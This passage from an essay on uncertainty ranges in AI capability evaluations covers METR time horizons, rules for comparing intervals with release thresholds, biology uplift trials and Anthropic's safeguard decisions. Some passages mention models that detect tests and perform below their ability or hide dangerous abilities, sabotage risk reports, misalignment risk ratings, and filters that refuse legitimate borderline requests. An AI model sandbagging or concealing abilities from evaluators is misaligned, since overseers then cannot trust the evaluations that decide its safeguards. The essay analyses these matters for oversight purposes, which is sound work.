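METR's intervals mainly reflect the chance involved in choosing the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell inside the old intervals. This offers only limited reassurance because METR expanded the old test rather than building an independent one, so errors in the shared tasks or in the shape of the curve would affect both sets of estimates.

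In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI models to test METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 25-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder than a three-minute one. Progress from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

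The statisticians' new estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which is the clearest demonstration that the intervals can fail to account for an error in the method. The new curves also predicted success better than the straight line did on tasks held out of the fitting, by all 12 measures tried. Most of the gain came from the same group of models, and for most single models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models more than the figures that caused alarm in 2026.

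It also warns that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested, which matters more for current readers. If there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, a small gain in ability could look like a leap on the chart. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 already depends on this untested range.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in how long tasks take people. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it may rest on a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Errors that all run in the same direction had larger effects. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that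 the task takes longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

The blog post is pseudonymous, and AI wrote nearly all of the code behind it, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The direction of the results agrees with METR's earlier note that counting failed attempts would lengthen the measured times.

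The doubling time also changed by less than 10% in every version of the post's analysis. This is because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratios between models stay the same. Only an error that grows with task length can change the trend. According to METR, the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Even if the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, this would add only one doubling to 13 and change the long-run rate by about 8%.

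The recent acceleration is much less certain. Lee's figures rise from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two doublings in six months. If errors in the long tasks produced one of those doublings, the doubling time over that period would be six months instead of three. METR reports that a colleague raised a similar concern, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which would also bias the trend, and asked METR for the data.

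A stable past trend can support very different forecasts. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data, and they matched it equally well, but their predictions differed widely. The interval around a dot on the chart describes only one existing AI model, so someone who extends the line to next year needs a separate, wider range for the forecast.

### METR's update of November 2026

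*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart on 20 November with new tasks, including some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier version. Longer tasks are the obvious way to give the intervals a firm upper limit, but they are expensive. Lee had calculated that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubted that many experienced programmers would agree to attempt one. Where METR has to estimate how long people would take, it replaces some of the old uncertainty with the kind that ErnestScribbler measured.

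Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Neither his headline, which says AI can now finish a week's worth of human work, nor the article's opening sentence mentions a success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon, like the headline figures on the earlier chart, the models are as likely to fail at such a task as to finish it, but a reader who takes the wording literally will expect them to succeed every time.

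The coverage was better at reporting that AI "still fails the judgment test", as the same headline put it. Newsroom America explains that the update included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both outlets put this limitation in their headlines. Marcus's corrections in May had also concerned the kind of task and the success rate, not the width of the interval. In these examples, writers more readily reported limitations they could put in words than one that consists of two numbers.

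Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. He inferred the horizons from an index that combines many other tests, not from METR's own measurements. For the same models and an 80% success rate, his inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he inferred 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data.

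Naam's extrapolation could explain part of that gap, and the companies chose what to measure and publish. But even a 95% interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6 would not stretch from 26.7 hours down to 12 minutes. Most of the gap has to come from the kind of work measured, since the first figure is for success on self-contained tasks with automatic marking and the second is for success on ordinary research work.

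## How a release rule can compare a range with a threshold

Before a company can use a range to make a release decision, it has to choose which part of the range to compare with the threshold. In the earlier invented test, the estimate was 55%, the range was 40% to 70%, and the company required stronger safeguards above 65%. A director who compares the estimate with the threshold will release the model as it is, while one who uses the upper end of the range will require stronger safeguards first.

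Any rule can fail in two ways. In an unsafe release, the company releases a model that is over the limit without the stronger safeguards, and people outside the company bear most of the risk. In a needless restriction, the company delays or limits a model that was under the limit, which hurts the company and its customers. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation denies people the benefits of a model and can also erode the trust evaluators will need when a real danger emerges.

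### Four rules

The simplest rule compares the point estimate with the threshold and ignores the range. Manufacturers approve production processes this way, and *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) points out that luck then affects the decision. According to *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (2026), luck matters most near the threshold. An AI model whose true score is just over the 65% threshold has about an even chance of scoring below it on a test.

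The upper-end rule allows release without extra safeguards only if the whole range is below the limit. The lower-end rule requires safeguards only if the whole range is above the limit. The fourth rule sets a warning level, here 60%, below the limit and requires safeguards when the estimate passes that level.

The table shows how often each rule fails on a 42-task test, using Wilson intervals, for a dangerous model with a true rate of 70% and a safe model with a true rate of 50%.

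| Add safeguards if | Successes needed | Unsafe release of the dangerous model | Needless restriction of the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is above 65% | 28 | 26% | 2% |
| The upper end is above 65% | 22 | 0.5% | 44% |
| The lower end is above 65% | 34 | 92% | Under 0.01% |
| The estimate is above 60% | 26 | 10% | 8% |

On a given test, changing the rule reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. The warning level looks like a good compromise here, but its five-point margin is arbitrary. That margin is less than one standard error on this test but would be several on a test of 2,000 tasks.

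A warning level can also allow for progress between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose "alert thresholds" are meant to flag when a model may become dangerous before the next risk assessment. It also criticises the developer for not defining its "safety buffer", so outsiders can't tell whether the margin covers measurement error, expected progress or both.

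Some engineers use both ends of the range. In a method for testing the sensors of driverless cars, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives a pass if the upper end is within the limit, a fail if the lower end is above it, and "not determined" otherwise. According to the paper, a "not determined" result can hide an exceeded limit. A company that releases an AI model with this result is in effect using the lower-end rule, and one that waits for more tests is using the upper-end rule.

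### How the size of the test changes the result

Under the upper-end rule, a developer with a safe model benefits from running a larger test. With 420 tasks instead of 42, the chance that the safe model is needlessly restricted falls from 44% to almost zero. Under the lower-end rule, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards benefits from testing less. The rule fails to require safeguards for the dangerous model 92% of the time with 42 tasks, but only 44% of the time with 420.

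Developers can exploit the upper-end rule too. They could keep adding tasks until the range happens to fall below the limit, or add near-copies of the same task, which narrow the reported range without adding much information. Fixing the number and variety of tasks in advance prevents both.

A small test may fail to rule out a danger even if the model never succeeds. After n independent attempts without a success, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers shows only that the rate is below about 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none in that run. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about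 30,000 if the model gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common trigger for cyber safeguards that resembles the lower-end rule. A model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network a fixed number of times, and the trigger fires if the lower end of the range for its success rate is above zero. They want to avoid a decision that depends on one lucky attempt. But with the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval they chose, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.3%, so the trigger fires after any success.

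Their rule is therefore much stricter than an ordinary lower-end rule. A developer would again prefer a smaller test, because a model with a 5% success rate would set off the trigger 40% of the time in ten attempts and 64% of the time in twenty. Anterola and colleagues sensibly require evaluators to register the number of attempts beforehand. They are less careful with models that failed all ten attempts, which they list as having success rates below 5%. A model with a rate of exactly 5% would fail all ten 60% of the time.

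### Weighing the two errors

The choice between rules depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm they would prevent if it is. A company that adds the safeguards pays C for certain. A company that leaves them out can expect to cause harm of pH on average. The safeguards are worth adding when pH is greater than C, which means:

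p > C/H

The 17% limit for salting icy roads came from the same calculation, $1,000 divided by $6,000.

Other versions of the formula give the same cutoff. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) divides the cost of a needless rejection by the sum of the costs of both errors. A company that wrongly leaves out the safeguards suffers the harm but saves their cost, so the error costs it H − C. Adding C for the opposite error gives H, so the cutoff is again C/H. Kaur uses the same rule to set the size of a test. If an unsafe release costs a hundred times as much as an unnecessary delay, the cutoff is about 1%, and evaluators who start from even odds need evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with evidence that strong takes 915 clean prompts, and for rates a hundred times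 lower, it takes about 92,000.

Under the formula, each of the simpler rules also implies a ratio of harm to the cost of the safeguards. With little prior information, an estimate exactly at the limit leaves about a 50% chance that the model is over it, so the point-estimate rule makes sense if the harm is twice the cost. When the upper end of a 95% range is at the limit, the chance is about 2.5%, so the upper-end rule makes sense if the harm is 40 times the cost. When the lower end is at the limit, the chance is about 97.5%, so the lower-end rule makes sense only if the harm barely exceeds the cost, which would be hard to defend for weapons of mass destruction.

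### A worked example from a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks.

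Because successes were rare, the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a company's policy requires safeguards if AI makes success more than twice as likely. The estimate is below that limit but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the point-estimate and upper-end rules again give different results.

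The cost rule uses the chance that the true uplift is above 2. Ratios are often roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve has its centre at 0.33 and a standard deviation of 1.26/3.92, or 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance that the uplift is over the limit is 13%. The approximation seems adequate, because it also gives an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

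Safeguards are then worth adding if H, the harm they would prevent, is more than about 7.6 times their cost. A man-made epidemic would do far more harm than that, but H is an average that also depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and succeed.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a biological trigger that would fire if the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift were above a limit such as 2. This means acting when the chance of exceeding the limit is above 10%, which suits a harm ten times as large as the loss from acting. On the lognormal curve, the 90th percentile for the laboratory trial is about 2.1, just enough to fire the trigger. However, they intend the trigger for expert estimates of the whole process of making and using a weapon, counting only uplift at the stages that currently hold attackers back. They acknowledge that these estimates do not yet exist, so nobody can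 apply the trigger today.

### Why "no significant difference" does not rule out uplift

A journalist could accurately report that the trial found no significant difference between the groups. The planned comparison, on the three core tasks, gave a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 (the pooled interval has the same upper end by coincidence). This result is compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed or two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected nearly 19% of the internet group to complete the tasks. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

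A non-significant result can mean that there is no real difference or that the test was too small to detect one, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains. Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible should use a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes how to show that one method is not much worse than another. Before seeing the data, researchers decide what difference would be too small to matter. They then check that the upper end of the 95% interval is below it. The upper-end rule applies this procedure to uplift.

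The trial does not pass with a limit of 2. It would have failed even if the two groups had succeeded equally often, because the upper end of the range would still have been around 3. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded without it, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

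*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon judged whether a model helped non-experts plan attacks. Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The minimum size is useful because even a trivial effect can be significant in a large enough trial. But requiring significance makes the method similar to the lower-end rule. Each group had 35 to 49 people, so a moderate real improvement could fail to reach significance and so not be counted.

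### Errors outside the interval

Critics can object that these rules handle sampling error precisely but ignore larger errors. Kaur shows that a clean test is no evidence about other kinds of prompt unless something links them to the ones tested. A model that detects a test may also perform below its ability. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and more practised users might achieve more.

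This is a serious problem for the upper-end rule, whose low rate of unsafe releases assumes that sampling is the only source of error. The cost rule is less vulnerable because it uses a probability, which can include other sources of uncertainty. If newer models raised every value in the laboratory estimate by 25%, the chance of an uplift above 2 would rise from 13% to 33%. Safeguards would then be worth adding to prevent a harm only three times their cost.

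*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with a probability for each. The inputs would include test results and information about attackers and defences, and analysts would update the network as evidence arrived. The final probability would still depend on judgement, so readers would need to see which inputs were measured and which were guessed.

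Evaluators can measure part of the elicitation problem by trying their procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. In an example from Kaur, testers detect the ability in 90% of dangerous models and wrongly report it in 10% of safe ones. If a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, finding nothing lowers that chance to 10%. If testers wrongly report the ability in 85% of safe models instead, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 40%. Testing the procedure on a known model is less useful if the new model hides its ability and the known one does not.

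### Can a company put a price on the harm?

Another objection is that H is unknown. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people discussing AI safety often infer the severity of harm instead of observing it, which makes acceptable limits hard to define. Anterola and colleagues' figures for cyberattacks show how rough such estimates are. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that unrestricted public access to one of the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion. They give no figure for the harm from biological attacks because there are almost no past cases to learn from.

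Rough figures can be enough for a release rule, because the rule requires only a comparison with a threshold. Even the lowest starting figure would put the added cybercrime at about $14 billion, well above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a benchmark. At least in their model, their conclusion about unrestricted access therefore holds for every starting figure, while their conclusion about access for vetted customers depends on which figure is used.

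For harms with no sensible common unit, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems, replaces the price with a probability budget, the highest chance of harm that a company will accept. The paper calls the budget a value judgement. The budget still implies a price for human lives, even though the board doesn't have to name one. A board that accepts a 13% chance of exceeding the limit is acting as if the harm were less than 7.6 times the cost of the safeguards. Gekker and colleagues argue for agreeing on capability thresholds when designing the tests. The same argument applies to the budget, because a board that sets it after seeing the result can choose whatever figure permits release.

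The answer also depends on whose losses the board counts. A company might bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counted only that share, it would add safeguards at a 13% risk only if the total harm was more than 76 times the cost of the safeguards.

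## What release records show about the use of ranges

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but with different safeguards. Both safeguard decisions drew on an uplift trial whose scores Anthropic published with uncertainty ranges, so readers can compare the ranges with the decisions.

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic activated the Level 3 safeguards for Opus 4 and released Sonnet 4 under Level 2, as it had Claude Sonnet 3.7.

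### An uplift trial with an undefined "±"

Each group in the trial had 8 to 10 people. The control group could use only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic calculated the uplift by comparing each model group's average score with the control group's.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
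| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis indicated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Only the 2.8 limit could be reached in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and an uplift of 5 would have required an average score of 125%. An uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an average of 70%, which is seven points above the Opus 4 group's average.

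Neither the trial's description nor its chart caption defines the "±". It is unlikely to be a standard error. With nine people in a group, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. In the control group, that would mean a few people scored close to 100% and nearly everyone else close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that every participant made critical errors. The "±" could easily be a standard deviation. It could also be half the width of a 95% confidence interval, in which case the standard deviation would be about 20 points.

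These two readings give different ranges for the uplift. If the "±" is a standard deviation, the standard error of the control group's average is 13/√9, or 4.3 points, which is 17% of that average. The Opus 4 group's standard error is also 4.3 points, which is 7% of its average. Combining the two gives √(0.17² + 0.07²), or about 0.19, as the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.37, and e^0.37 is about 1.44, so the 95% range runs from 2.53/1.44 to 2.53 × 1.44. The table gives the results for both models under both readings, along with the chance that the true uplift is above 2.8.

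| Meaning of "±" | Sonnet 4 range | Chance above 2.8 | Opus 4 range | Chance above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.5% | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.95 to 3.0 | 5% | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |

The upper end of the range for Opus 4 is above the 2.8 limit on either reading of the "±", but for Sonnet 4 it is below the limit on the first reading only. A director who required the whole range to be below 2.8 would have approved Sonnet 4 under Level 2 on the first reading and refused it on the second. Using a t-distribution to allow for the small groups raises Sonnet 4's upper end on the first reading only to about 2.6, so the two decisions would still differ.

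Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a much larger share of 25% than of 63%. If the control group's true average were 20%, the uplifts would be about 3.2 and 2.1, and if it were 30%, about 2.1 and 1.4. Both models' results depend on the same nine or so people, so an unusually weak control group would have made both models look more dangerous. Recruiting more people who used only the internet would have been the most efficient way to narrow both ranges.

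### Why only one model got the stronger safeguards

A rule that compared the estimates with 2.8 would have cleared both models. Anthropic was more cautious with Opus 4, writing that the model's result was "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for Level 3. It called the stronger safeguards precautionary and provisional. It did not state how close a result had to be, or mention a range for the uplift. This reasoning resembles setting a warning level below the limit without giving it a number. The evaluation of developers' safety frameworks discussed earlier criticised another company's alert thresholds for the same omission.

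The decisions would also fit a rule based on the upper end of the range, if the "±" is a standard deviation. But there is no sign that Anthropic calculated that range, and the trial was only one of several reasons for the decisions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain areas and no significant increase from Sonnet 4. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. None of these judgements has an uncertainty range. Opus 4 might well have received the Level 3 safeguards even if its uplift had been 2.2.

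Anthropic had set a rule-out level of 50% and a rule-in level of 80% for the two virology tasks. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on them, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic had set out to show that Sonnet 4 was below the Level 3 threshold, but both of the model's scores were above the rule-out level. Anthropic noted instead that the model remained below the rule-in level. Its scheme called for more testing when a score fell between the two levels, and the company had other evidence, but a reader who knew only the 50% limit would have expected a different conclusion.

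On the test of 33 knowledge questions, both models did better than experts on 17, well short of the limit of 27 (82%). The Wilson interval for 17 out of 33 runs from about 35% to 67%, clearly below the limit, so here the range would have supported Anthropic's reading of the score. Anthropic gave the result little weight because the human grading was unreliable, a problem the interval does not cover.

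For Sonnet 4, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53 under the same grading scheme. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need Level 3. The increase from 1.53 to 1.70 is about 11%, far too small for a trial of this size to measure. Six successive 11% increases would raise the uplift from 1.53 to about 2.9, and a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never notice the uplift crossing the limit. Anthropic warned of a similar "frog-boiling effect" in another of its biology tests.

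The trial also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. If the released version had scored five points higher, its uplift would have been about 1.9, and the upper end of the range would have been 2.7 or 3.3, depending on what the "±" means. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

### Where Anthropic used margins, and where it used averages

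Anthropic tested whether its models could do programming work that takes a person two to eight hours, and compared their average scores directly with its thresholds. In one test, the threshold was solving half of 42 problems on average. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 over ten runs, or 40%, and Anthropic recorded it as below the threshold. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 26% to 55%. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because averaging ten runs removes some of the chance variation. Still, under a strict rule that the upper end of the interval must be below the threshold, the test would probably not have ruled out the capability.

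Anthropic also acted on the average in a second programming test, which had a limit of 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Anthropic counted both as above the limit and stopped treating the test as able to rule out the ability. The Wilson interval for Sonnet 4 starts at 15%, so the model's true rate might have been below 20%. Because the test was meant to rule out the ability, acting on the average was the cautious choice here, although it was the lenient choice in the test with 42 problems.

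Anthropic did refer to margins when it compared models. With the Level 3 safeguards, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, which the company described as "well within the margin of error" of Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 98.96% ± 0.22%, so its range started at 98.74%, only 0.02 percentage points below Opus 4's score. The models may still be equally safe, since Opus 4's score also has a margin. But "well within" would lead a lay reader to think the scores were nearly identical.

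Anthropic used the phrase again in September 2026, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error. In both examples, citing the margin played down an apparent decline in safety. That may be statistically correct, but a consistent policy would give margins the same attention when a dangerous ability appears to be just below a limit.

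The directors and the public also saw different numbers. Anthropic tested several versions of each model during training. The report for its leaders contained every score that any version had achieved, while the published card mainly gives the final versions' scores. Using the highest score builds in some caution. If four versions were equally capable and their errors were unrelated, the highest of their scores would on average be about one standard error too high. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions. Directors might add another safety margin if they mistook the highest score for a best estimate, or discount it if they knew it tended to be too high.

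### When the scores passed the limits

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would have required additional precautions. Test scores no longer settled the question because, according to the system card, the model had roughly reached the limits below which Anthropic could simply rule this out. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on staff members' impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on an internal survey.

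None of the 16 people surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon. All four researchers surveyed about Opus 4 had also said no. In 2025, Anthropic's condition for ruling this out was that fewer than half of the participants thought the model could do the job. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 4 goes up to 49%, which just meets that condition, and for 0 out of 16 it goes up to 19%.

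The larger survey gives a narrower range for what staff believe, but it is only weak evidence of whether they are right. Some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools, and asking 100 more employees would not show whether it could. One test gave some support to that view, because an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance.

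Outside reviewers raised similar objections to a survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly worded, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Of these problems, a confidence interval would have revealed only the small sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey itself, so most readers could not have calculated an interval.

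Anthropic had partly prepared for this difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. Like the provisional safeguards for Opus 4, this let the company act on its doubts without first estimating how likely it was that the model had crossed the threshold. The approach is sensible when a precaution is easy to take, as writing a report is, but it would be harder to sustain for stronger measures such as delaying a release.

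### Risk levels in words

Anthropic put more emphasis on overall judgements of risk during 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its main claims about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) as a chain of verbal probabilities. The headings describe one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", a step in the argument for that claim as "somewhat unlikely", and limiting the harm as "somewhat likely". Such words can reflect the evidence better than a precise figure, since nobody can calculate most of these probabilities from test scores. But two directors could agree with the same heading and still disagree about whether to release the model, if one reads "very unlikely" as one in 20 and the other as one in a thousand.

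The August report also raised Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In September, the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their system card attributes the higher risk rating to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The uncertainty that changed this assessment came from unexpected events, not from the width of an interval around a score, and it did not stop the release.

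Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had supported the earlier judgement. Anthropic again compared the model with a predecessor, and the summary of the decision again gives no range.

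For cyberattacks, Anthropic widened a margin in the safeguards. It set Fable 5.1's filters, which block requests that look dangerous, to block more borderline requests while it worked on the filters' accuracy. Some legitimate users therefore have requests refused because of the uncertainty. Anthropic attributed the change to the model's stronger cyber abilities, so a higher estimate of the danger led to the wider margin.

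*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another commentary by Zvi, lists complaints from the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including that the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. If that description is right, a wide uncertainty range constrains the company less than before. Under Anthropic's approach to Opus 4, being unable to rule out a danger was enough to require stronger safeguards, while the newer policy gives the company's leaders more discretion over how to respond.

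### A numerical threshold inside the range

Anthropic still uses some numbers. Its July 2026 policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains it as two conditions. First, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect it to be. Second, it must be plausible that automation is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

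Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Zvi, the card estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and a later card gave about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9, published on 5 November, was higher partly because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October. An outsider who tracked only the public models would have had a lower estimate and no reason to suspect that the range was too low.

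Whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the line at 2 depends heavily on the decision rule, because METR's estimate is below 2 but its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a credible interval and fit a lognormal curve to it, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is close to even, at about 40% with the curve centred on the estimate and 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval.

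The definition of the threshold matters as much as the interval. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If only that part counts, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.7, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The conditions Cotra describes do not seem to require this subtraction, but Anthropic's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" could suggest it. The baseline also matters, because if AI was already helping with research in 2025, the earlier rate of progress was inflated and the true acceleration is larger than it looks.

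METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors speed up. METR added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the reasons for favouring one part of the interval.

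Anthropic and METR also reached different conclusions about earlier models. Anthropic's August report concluded that its models were still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could easily miss that a model can cross an early warning threshold while the danger is still small.

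METR's other review of the August report was based on much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. This kind of outside review gives less reason to trust a risk level, because a reviewer who sees only the company's written argument can test its logic but not the data behind it.

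Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in a filing with the US securities regulator that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. The warning included neither METR's estimate nor its range, but it did indicate that the company expected the figure to rise, which the range does not. For a threshold that also covers expected progress, a forecast is more relevant than a precise measurement of the past year.

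Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a less definite reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. Both are specialists who had read the same estimate, so they probably differ more in how they apply the policy than in how well they understand intervals.

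### The delay to January

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News was among the first to report the delay, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay applied to training, not a release, and Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remained available.

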